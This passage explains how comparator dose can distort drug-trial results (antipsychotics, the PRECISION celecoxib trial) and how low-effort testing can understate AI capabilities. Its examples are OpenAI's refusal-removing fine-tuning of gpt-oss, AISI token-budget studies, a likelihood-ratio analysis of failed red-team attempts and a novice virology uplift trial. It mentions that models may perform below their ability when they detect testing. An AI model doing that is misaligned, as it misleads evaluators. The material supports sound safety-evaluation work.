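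They found no consistent sign that high doses of haloperidol had made the newer drugs look more effective. For eight drugs, they could split the results at a haloperidol dose of 12 mg. Olanzapine, quetiapine and risperidone had a larger advantage over the higher doses, but the other five did slightly or clearly better against the lower ones. This is good evidence against a general effect of haloperidol dose on measured benefit.

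The dose may still matter for individual drugs. Overall, four newer drugs (amisulpride, clozapine, olanzapine and risperidone) relieved symptoms better than the older ones. In trials that used 12 mg of haloperidol or less, clozapine and olanzapine kept a clear advantage, but risperidone's almost disappeared. There were no such trials of amisulpride.

The difference is easier to see in side effects. Leucht and colleagues measured movement problems by how many patients needed an antiparkinsonian drug, which relieves stiffness and tremor. The table gives each newer drug's relative risk compared with haloperidol.

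| Newer drug | Haloperidol above 12 mg | Haloperidol 12 mg or less |
|---|---|---|
| Clozapine | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Olanzapine | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Aripiprazole | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Sertindole | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Ziprasidone | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Risperidone | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Zotepine | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Quetiapine | 0.75 | 0.33 |

For six of the eight drugs, the advantage was smaller when the haloperidol dose was lower. Leucht and colleagues attribute the opposite result with quetiapine to two unusual trials. They describe the effect of dose as small and not always consistent. That understates the effect for risperidone, which reduced the need for antiparkinsonian drugs by 57% compared with high doses of haloperidol but by only 26% compared with lower doses.

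Most of the newer drugs caused fewer movement problems than haloperidol, even when the haloperidol dose was below 7.5 mg. Only 12 trials used doses this low, but their results support Geddes and colleagues' finding that high comparator doses exaggerated a real difference.

Investigators can also reduce haloperidol's side effects by giving everyone taking it an antiparkinsonian drug from the start. Across 11 trials in which patients on an older antipsychotic received this preventive treatment, clozapine and olanzapine still caused fewer movement problems than the older drug, but risperidone did not. Leucht and colleagues don't recommend antiparkinsonian drugs for every patient, since many would never have had movement problems and the drugs also have side effects.

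Later reviews used network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. For example, researchers can estimate how drug A compares with drug B from separate trials that compared each with placebo. *Comparative Efficacy and Tolerability of 15 Antipsychotic Drugs in Schizophrenia* included only two older drugs, haloperidol and chlorpromazine. *Comparative Efficacy and Tolerability of 32 Oral Antipsychotics for the Acute Treatment* (2019) covered 17 older drugs and 402 trials, and found that antipsychotics differ more in side effects than in how well they work.

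The 2019 review also repeated its main analysis, which covered symptoms, without trials that had unfair dose comparisons, and its conclusions hardly changed. That result is little evidence of whether unfair doses distorted the findings on side effects. Comparing each drug with placebo doesn't remove the problem either, because haloperidol causes more movement problems at 20 mg than at 5 mg whatever the control group takes.

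### The dose of celecoxib in PRECISION

Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. Celecoxib and rofecoxib mainly block COX-2, so their makers hoped they would spare the stomach.

In a placebo-controlled trial, rofecoxib nearly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related events, from 0.78 to 1.5 per 100 people a year, according to *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004. The FDA let celecoxib stay on the market but ordered a trial of its effect on the heart (Reed and Nissen, 2019, *NSAID choice*).

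Pfizer, which made celecoxib, paid for that trial, PRECISION. *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen, Yeomans and colleagues, 2016) reports on 24,081 people with arthritis who needed a daily painkiller and had heart disease or a raised risk of it. The investigators randomly assigned them to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen.

The rules on dose depended on the kind of arthritis. If a patient with rheumatoid arthritis was still in pain, the investigators could raise the dose of any of the three drugs. About 90% of participants had osteoarthritis, and for them the investigators could raise the dose of naproxen or ibuprofen but not celecoxib, because regulators did not allow more than 200 mg of celecoxib a day for that condition.

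| Daily dose | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 mg | 750 mg | 1,800 mg |
| Highest allowed in rheumatoid arthritis | 400 mg | 1,000 mg | 2,400 mg |
| Average during the trial | 209 mg | 852 mg | 2,045 mg |
| Average as a share of the highest | 52% | 85% | 85% |

The main outcome was death from cardiovascular causes, a non-fatal heart attack or a non-fatal stroke. It occurred in 2.3% of people on celecoxib, 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The hazard ratio for celecoxib was 0.93 compared with naproxen (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.13) and 0.85 compared with ibuprofen (0.70 to 1.04).

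### Non-inferiority and dropout

PRECISION was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether celecoxib was worse than the other drugs by more than a margin fixed in advance. To pass, celecoxib needed a hazard ratio of 1.12 or less, and the upper end of the confidence interval could not exceed 1.33, which meant ruling out an increase in heart risk of more than a third. Celecoxib passed easily, since the data ruled out an increase of more than about 13% compared with naproxen.

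During the trial, 68.8% of participants stopped taking their assigned drug, and 27.4% left follow-up altogether. As in the aspirin trials, people who stop their drugs dilute the difference between the groups. This can make it easier for a sponsor to show non-inferiority, although it works against a sponsor trying to show that one drug is better.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Participants took their drug for an average of 20 months and stayed in follow-up for 34, so they were on treatment for about 60% of the time. Suppose celecoxib raised heart risk by 20% compared with naproxen, but only while people were taking it. The ratio over the whole period would be:

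0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.12

That is just low enough to meet the limit on the hazard ratio, so the investigators also ran an analysis that counted only events that occurred while people were taking their drug or within 30 days of stopping. They had raised the allowed upper limit for this analysis from 1.33 to 1.40, after enrolment went more slowly than planned and fewer people than expected had heart attacks or strokes. The result would have met the original limit too, because the hazard ratio compared with naproxen was 0.90, with an upper limit of 1.15.

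This second analysis makes it unlikely that dropout hid a large difference, but it is less reliable than the first because different kinds of people may stop each drug. Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that losing so many participants makes the findings hard to interpret.

### Were the doses in PRECISION unequal?

One objection is that celecoxib looked safe because patients took little of it. Nissen and colleagues accept that the dose cap may have given celecoxib a safety advantage, but add that patients on the other two drugs also averaged less than the maximum. This only partly answers the objection, because those patients averaged 85% of the maximum and celecoxib patients averaged 52%. According to MDedge's *PRECISION exonerates celecoxib*, Nissen defended the doses when he presented the trial, saying that patients started on FDA-approved doses and could go up to the most that local regulators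 allowed.

The pain scores are a stronger defence. On a 100 mm scale, pain fell by 9.3 mm on celecoxib, 9.5 mm on ibuprofen and 10.2 mm on naproxen. Naproxen's advantage was statistically significant, but far below the 13.7 mm that Nissen and colleagues count as a noticeable difference. If 209 mg of celecoxib relieves pain about as well as 2,045 mg of ibuprofen, then the doses were roughly equal in pain relief, whatever share of the maximum dose each represents. However, because so many people stopped taking their drugs, the scores could hide a modest difference in strength.

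The daily dose of celecoxib in PRECISION was also typical of practice. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* estimates that 80% to 90% of people on celecoxib take 200 mg once a day, and PRECISION split the same daily amount into two doses.

The dose cap matters more for the trial's other findings. Serious stomach and bowel events were about 30% less common on celecoxib than on naproxen, and serious kidney events were about 40% less common than on ibuprofen. A higher dose of celecoxib might have narrowed those gaps, so these findings also apply only at moderate doses.

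### Why the result does not cover higher doses

A non-inferiority result applies only to the doses tested. Suppose 200 mg of celecoxib and a normal dose of naproxen each raise heart risk by 20% compared with placebo. The ratio of their risks is 1.0, so celecoxib passes the non-inferiority test. If 400 mg of celecoxib raises the risk by 80%, the ratio is 1.8 ÷ 1.2, or 1.5, and celecoxib fails.

The 80% figure comes from a pooled analysis of six placebo-controlled trials of celecoxib, with 7,950 patients, described in *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*.

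| Celecoxib dose | Hazard ratio compared with placebo (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 400 mg once a day | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.0) |
| 200 mg twice a day | 1.8 (1.1 to 3.1) |
| 400 mg twice a day | 3.1 (1.5 to 6.1) |

The intervals are wide, and the first two rows show different risks for the same daily total. Taking the drug once instead of twice a day may be safer, or the difference may be chance. But the risk at 800 mg a day was clearly raised, and none of the six trials tested 200 mg a day, the dose most people take. PRECISION filled that gap but did not change the evidence on higher doses.

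In the celecoxib group, only the 813 people with rheumatoid arthritis were allowed more than 200 mg a day. If heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were as common among them as in the whole group, they had about 19 such events, far too few to judge the safety of 400 mg. Nissen and colleagues say that their results do not show that high doses are safe.

### When the comparator causes the same harm

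PRECISION had no placebo group, so it cannot show whether any of the three drugs is safe for the heart. The results would have looked the same whether all three drugs raised the risk by half or none did. The MEDAL programme, which compared etoricoxib, another COX-2 drug, with the older painkiller diclofenac, has the same limitation. *Balancing the evidence* reports no difference between the two drugs in heart attacks and other events caused by blood clots. Blood pressure rose in both groups, though, which is a reason not to take the similar event rates as proof that either drug is harmless.

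The antipsychotic trials show how the choice of comparator can reveal or hide a harm. In Leucht and colleagues' review, people on clozapine gained 3.4 kg more than people on haloperidol. They gained only 0.3 kg more than people on low-potency older drugs such as chlorpromazine, which also cause weight gain, and chance could easily explain that difference.

Movement side effects followed the same pattern. All nine newer drugs caused fewer of them than haloperidol, but only clozapine clearly caused fewer than the low-potency drugs. A company could therefore make a new drug look better on movement problems by comparing it with haloperidol, or on weight gain by comparing it with chlorpromazine. Both trials could be accurate and honestly reported, but readers would need to see both comparisons, or a comparison with placebo, to judge both harms.

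Even so, the comparison with an existing drug is often the one a doctor needs. Everyone in PRECISION had needed an anti-inflammatory painkiller for at least six months, and people who could manage on paracetamol were not eligible. Nissen and colleagues judged it unethical to give the participants a placebo for years. Patients like these have to take something, so their doctors need to know which drug is least likely to harm them. The trial is much less useful for someone with a mildly sore knee who could do without a painkiller.

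### Checking the doses in a trial

A reader can test any comparison of two drugs by asking whether the doses were equivalent in effect and typical of clinical practice. The dispute over enalapril in PARADIGM-HF was about much the same questions.

Comparing how well each drug relieved the illness at the doses patients took helps to judge whether those doses were equivalent, and the pain scores in PRECISION allow this. The share of the maximum dose is a poor guide, because some maximums are much further above the dose patients need than others. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, another analysis from 2026, found that aripiprazole achieves nearly all its benefit at about 10 mg a day. Doctors may prescribe up to 30 mg, so a trial that gave half the maximum would still give more than most patients need.

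Prescribing records can show whether a trial's dose is typical. Lieberman and colleagues give the average US doses at the time of CATIE and describe them as generally similar to those in the trial.

| Drug | Average daily dose in CATIE | Average daily dose prescribed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 20.1 mg | 14 mg |
| Quetiapine | 543 mg | 388 mg |
| Risperidone | 3.9 mg | 3.8 mg |
| Ziprasidone | 113 mg | 125 mg |

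That is true of risperidone and ziprasidone, but patients in CATIE took about 40% more olanzapine and quetiapine than patients elsewhere. The higher dose may help explain why patients stayed on olanzapine longest, and may also have added to their weight gain. The doses in CATIE were therefore worth checking, even though the trial was publicly funded and its designers chose the comparator carefully.

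The two parts of the test can give different results. Doses of 15 or 20 mg of haloperidol were common in practice but higher than patients needed for the drug to work. A trial against those doses correctly showed that hospitals' patients would have fewer movement problems on risperidone, but it did not show that prescribing less haloperidol would achieve part of the same improvement at almost no cost.

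## AI models tested with less effort than an attacker could make

Testing an AI model for a dangerous capability with too little effort can hide what the model can do, much as testing a drug at too low a dose can hide its harm. A model that does badly on a quick test may do much better for someone who retrains it, gives it tools and lets it keep trying.

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models it released on August 5, 2025. Anyone can download and retrain them, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them or add protections later. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained the larger model before release to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They concluded that it was still less capable than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, and that it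 added little to the risk from other open-weight models. Those findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

### Ability and willingness

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for dangerous help, so a low test score could mean that the released model was unable to help or only that it was unwilling. One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version retrained for biology scored higher than the experts.

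The zero is the right figure for someone who only asks the released model for help, but not for an attacker who can retrain it. Wallace and colleagues point out that other developers have nonetheless estimated the possible harm from their open-weight releases by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusals are more reassuring when a model runs only on a company's own servers, because the company can add protections as problems appear.

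Refusals lower a model's score more on some tests than on others. The released model never refused on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and rarely refused on the other biology tests, most of which use harmless questions to stand in for dangerous ones. Its scores on both sets of tests therefore measured its ability, though not what retraining could add.

### How OpenAI imitated an attacker

OpenAI considered an attacker who has technical skill, understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but cannot build a model as good from scratch.

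The researchers made one version of gpt-oss that complied with dangerous requests, and others that they also trained for biology or cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own training methods, gave the models a web browser or a computer terminal, and chose gpt-oss's longest reasoning setting. They released none of these versions.

For biology, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the models with scientists who hold PhDs.

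| Biology test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%, or 42% for the median expert | Lower than both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower |

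The retrained model knew a great deal but was poor at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. On hands-on knowledge, it did better than about four in five individual experts but worse than the group's pooled answers.

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. The trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, no model succeeded unaided.

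Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and stopping too soon, and think this explains why specialist training added so little. But they acknowledge that better software around a model, to track its progress and divide up the work, can improve results. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the simple set-up as well as the model.

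### The number of attempts

An attacker can also try again. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues used this formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* measures how far the attempts differ from one another. If they are independent, *α* is 1. If *p* is 10%, 12 independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. But a model often repeats the same mistake. If *α* is 0.5, the 12 attempts have the same chance as about 3.5 independent ones, which is 31%.

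Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The figure is rough because they extended the curve beyond the number of attempts they made. An attacker searching public source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but one targeting a live system probably cannot.

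### How the comparisons shaped the conclusion

Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, a model's biology capability is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. In Wallace and colleagues' results, retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on hands-on knowledge but did worse on the other three biology tests and in cybersecurity. By the same standard, it was also below High.

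However, METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models and reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to High in biology. The model had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, falling short only on the one about published laboratory protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below High o3 was. A comparison with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI began treating as High in biology in July 2025, would have helped readers judge this.

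OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not retrain these models, and on its own tests it ran them without a browser. This was a cautious choice for a company arguing that its release added little risk, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Even so, at least one of the other models came close to gpt-oss on most tests. The exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the others.

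The baseline also changed during the study. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with retrained gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss now seemed to add less risk, even though the model was as capable as before.

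This way of measuring risk can miss a large cumulative increase when many companies use it. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one already available. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The practice extends beyond open-weight models, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several AI companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

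### Four choices that lower a measured capability

| Choice | How it can make a model look less dangerous | What OpenAI did with gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testers use the released model, which refuses | Retrained it to comply and to do better in each field |
| Effort and attempts | Testers allow one short attempt | Used the longest reasoning setting and counted the best of 12 attempts at hacking challenges |
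| Tools | Testers leave out a browser or software that an attacker would use | Supplied a browser and a terminal in a fairly simple set-up |
| Baseline | Testers compare the model with one that is already capable | Used o3 and rival open-weight models |

Testing a weak version of a model, putting little effort into the test, or leaving out tools lowers the model's score. Comparing the model with a strong baseline doesn't change the score but makes it look less important, much as an equally harmful comparator does for a drug's harms in a trial.

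OpenAI's results on ordinary tests show how much reasoning effort and tools can change a single model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, gpt-oss-120b scored 5.2% with the shortest reasoning setting and no tools. The longest setting raised that to 14.9%, and adding tools raised it to 19.0%. A tester who reported only the 5.2% would have been accurate but would have missed nearly three quarters of the score the model could reach.

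More effort does not always raise a model's score. On the multiple-choice biology test, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and took its most common answer, but this did not improve the score. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points. They still think the model may be able to do better than it did in their tests, because their training data were limited and their tools were basic.

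### How scores rise with the testing budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of effort more widely by varying how many tokens a model may use on a task. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a higher limit lets it work for longer.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the compute budgets that published tests usually allow with larger ones. The table gives the average gain from the larger budgets across six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

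| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

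The two software tests already allow large budgets, so the small gains on them do not show that effort is unimportant there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench, by contrast, usually has a small budget, and a much larger one still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

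Feedback also increased the gain from extra attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, but by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the smaller figure overstates what a real user would gain without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any answer was right, and the user would not know which answer to trust.

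AISI suggests that extra effort helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, and less where feedback is slow or unreliable. If so, low-effort tests will usually understate a model's hacking ability more than its ability in laboratory biology, where a person may wait days to learn whether a step has worked.

Results on AISI's own cybersecurity tasks support the first half of that claim. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at the same success rate rises to 14 hours.

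The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed budget understates their ability more. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Large budgets are expensive, however, and the returns diminish. In an earlier study of cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. If each doubling adds three points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 13 points, and gaining another 13 requires raising it to a billion.

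MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stops rising after a certain number of tokens, regardless of when the models were released. However, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

Testers therefore need to check whether the score has levelled off before they treat it as a model's limit. They may be able to learn part of this with less computation. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs limited to a million tokens each can distinguish one generation of models from the next. But it also finds that new models gain abilities that are hard to predict from older results, and those abilities matter most in a test for danger.

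### What a failed attempt is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate how much a failed attempt should change our minds. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure finds a dangerous capability in a model that has it. Let *q*₀ be the chance that it seems to find one in a model that lacks it, for instance because a grader makes a mistake. If the procedure finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

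(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)

We update our view by multiplying the odds that the model is capable by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes the capability very unlikely.

Suppose we initially think a model is as likely to have a capability as to lack it. A tester spends an afternoon with the released version and finds nothing. This test would find the capability in only 10% of capable models, and would give a false alarm for 1% of incapable ones. A negative result is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91, times as likely for a capable model as for an incapable one, so the probability that the model is capable falls from 50% to 48%.

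Now suppose a well-funded team retrains the model, gives it good tools, allows it many attempts and also finds nothing. This procedure would detect the capability in 90% of models that have it and give a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, so the probability that the model has the capability falls to just under 10%. Both testers could truthfully report that they found no dangerous capability.

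Twenty-four of the weak attempts would provide as much evidence as the strong one, but only if the weak attempts were independent. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has made only one attempt.

A high success rate does not make a procedure informative if false alarms are also common. If a procedure finds the capability in 90% of capable models but also seems to find it in 85% of incapable ones, finding nothing is 0.67 times as likely with a capable model as with an incapable one. That result lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 50% to 40%. The formula also treats capability as something a model either has or lacks, so testers must first decide how much ability counts.

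### Positive controls

Testers can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. They run the same procedure on it several times and count how often they find the capability. If they usually miss it, failing to find the capability in another model is only weak evidence that it is absent. According to Kaur, developers often have such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. A control can be misleading if the model under test detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability, because the procedure will then work less well on that model than on the control.

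The gpt-oss study had no positive control for its simulated networks. Every model scored zero unaided, and OpenAI had no human results for comparison, though its researchers expected that a security professional could complete all five networks. The models may have lacked the skill, or the set-up may have prevented even a capable model from succeeding. The hacking challenges are easier to interpret because o3 scored higher than gpt-oss on them, so the test could detect greater ability than gpt-oss had.

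AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete an attack on one of its simulated networks. Some models completed the attack, but none with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that looked for a completed attack with a limit of 10 million tokens would have missed the ability even in models that had it. In that test, *q*₁ would have been about zero, so a model's failure would have been no evidence that it lacked the ability.

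### What developers promise and what they report

Some developers say in their safety frameworks that they will match their testing effort to the resources of likely attackers. To check this, readers need to know which attackers the developer had in mind, how much training, computing and time its testers used, and which tools and how many attempts they allowed.

Most AI companies' safety frameworks are vague about how much the company must do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies against standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%, and a company that combined the best practice of all 12 would have scored only 39%. Many commitments include phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which let the company decide how much to do. The scores measure written commitments,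 so a company may do better or worse in practice.

Published results also often leave out important details. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents on advanced models and found only one result for a yes-or-no harm that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents gave enough information to judge how independent repeated trials were.

By comparison, OpenAI disclosed a lot about how it tested gpt-oss, including the kind of attacker it assumed, the tools it supplied and the number of attempts. It also let outside experts criticise the methods before release, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It did not adopt a recommendation to have the model choose the best of several answers on every test, because it expected little further gain.

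In its review, METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it needed the company's approval to publish its account. METR also judged that one of its six most urgent requests, for clear criteria for the High level, was only partly met. Readers can therefore see roughly how hard OpenAI tried, but not what result would have stopped the release.

Outside reviewers could check details that a company does not want to publish. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and how external reviewers examine them. Those reviewers would be well placed to compare the effort testers made with the effort an attacker could make.

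### Does maximum effort overstate ordinary misuse?

Most people who might misuse an AI model have neither a seven-figure budget nor machine-learning experts. They will use the model as they find it, perhaps for an hour, so results from OpenAI's best training methods overstate what they could do. Wallace and colleagues accept part of this point. They regard their results as closer to an upper bound on the help a novice could get, because assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

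That is a good reason not to treat the maximum as a forecast of typical misuse. It is a weaker reason to ignore the maximum when deciding whether to release an open-weight model, because the person who retrains the model may not be the one who misuses it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result. A novice could then download a more capable model without having the start-up's skill or money. OpenAI's assumptions about attackers did not cover this case, and METR was not asked to assess it.

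AISI notes that as the price per token falls, more people can afford token budgets that were once too expensive. If this happens after a release, a company can strengthen the protections on a model it hosts, but not on one that people have already downloaded. Testers of open-weight models therefore have to consider what attackers will be able to afford in a few years.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets. This shows what both people with few resources and well-funded groups could do. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights should rely more on the high-budget results, while one deciding how closely to monitor ordinary users of a hosted model can learn more from the low-budget results. Neither set of results shows how much a novice would achieve with the model's help. Measuring that requires an experiment with human participants.

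## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core steps, a difference that chance could easily explain.

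The models had done much better on written tests. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed.

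The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. It also provides little evidence about trained people or newer models.

### Who took part and what they could use

The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and advertised it at universities, on social media and at community events. Participants had to be adults who were free for the whole eight weeks and had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, against 100 in the general population. Higher scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a random sample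 of adults would probably have done worse.

Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and textbooks. They could also read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

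The AI group had the same internet access, plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success in the middle three. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

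The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and employees of several AI companies helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the trial began, which left less room for anyone to shape the result afterwards. However, they lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

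### Results

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Relative chance of success (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
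| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The main result compares four successes in the AI group with five in the internet group. It is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by 10 percentage points or raising it by 7, and a 7-point rise would roughly double the rate.

Hong and colleagues sized the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The success rate they saw was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula Kaur applies to failed attempts, someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40% after a non-significant result. The actual counts slightly favour the internet group, which is somewhat stronger evidence against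 a doubling than the lack of significance alone.

There are signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days). It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, with more of its members reaching each one. These 21 results are not independent, because if more of a group's members start a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at each later step.

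Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI would make success 1.42 times as likely in a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend, which is fair if readers keep in mind that the trend may be zero.

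One comparison did reach significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. But this comparison excludes people after randomisation, a practice drug regulators rightly distrust. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

### Trained people, teams and longer projects

It is unclear whether people with laboratory training would gain more or less from AI than novices. Novices have more to learn, but a trained person asks more precise questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. In the trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but no participant had enough experience for us to conclude much about graduate biologists.

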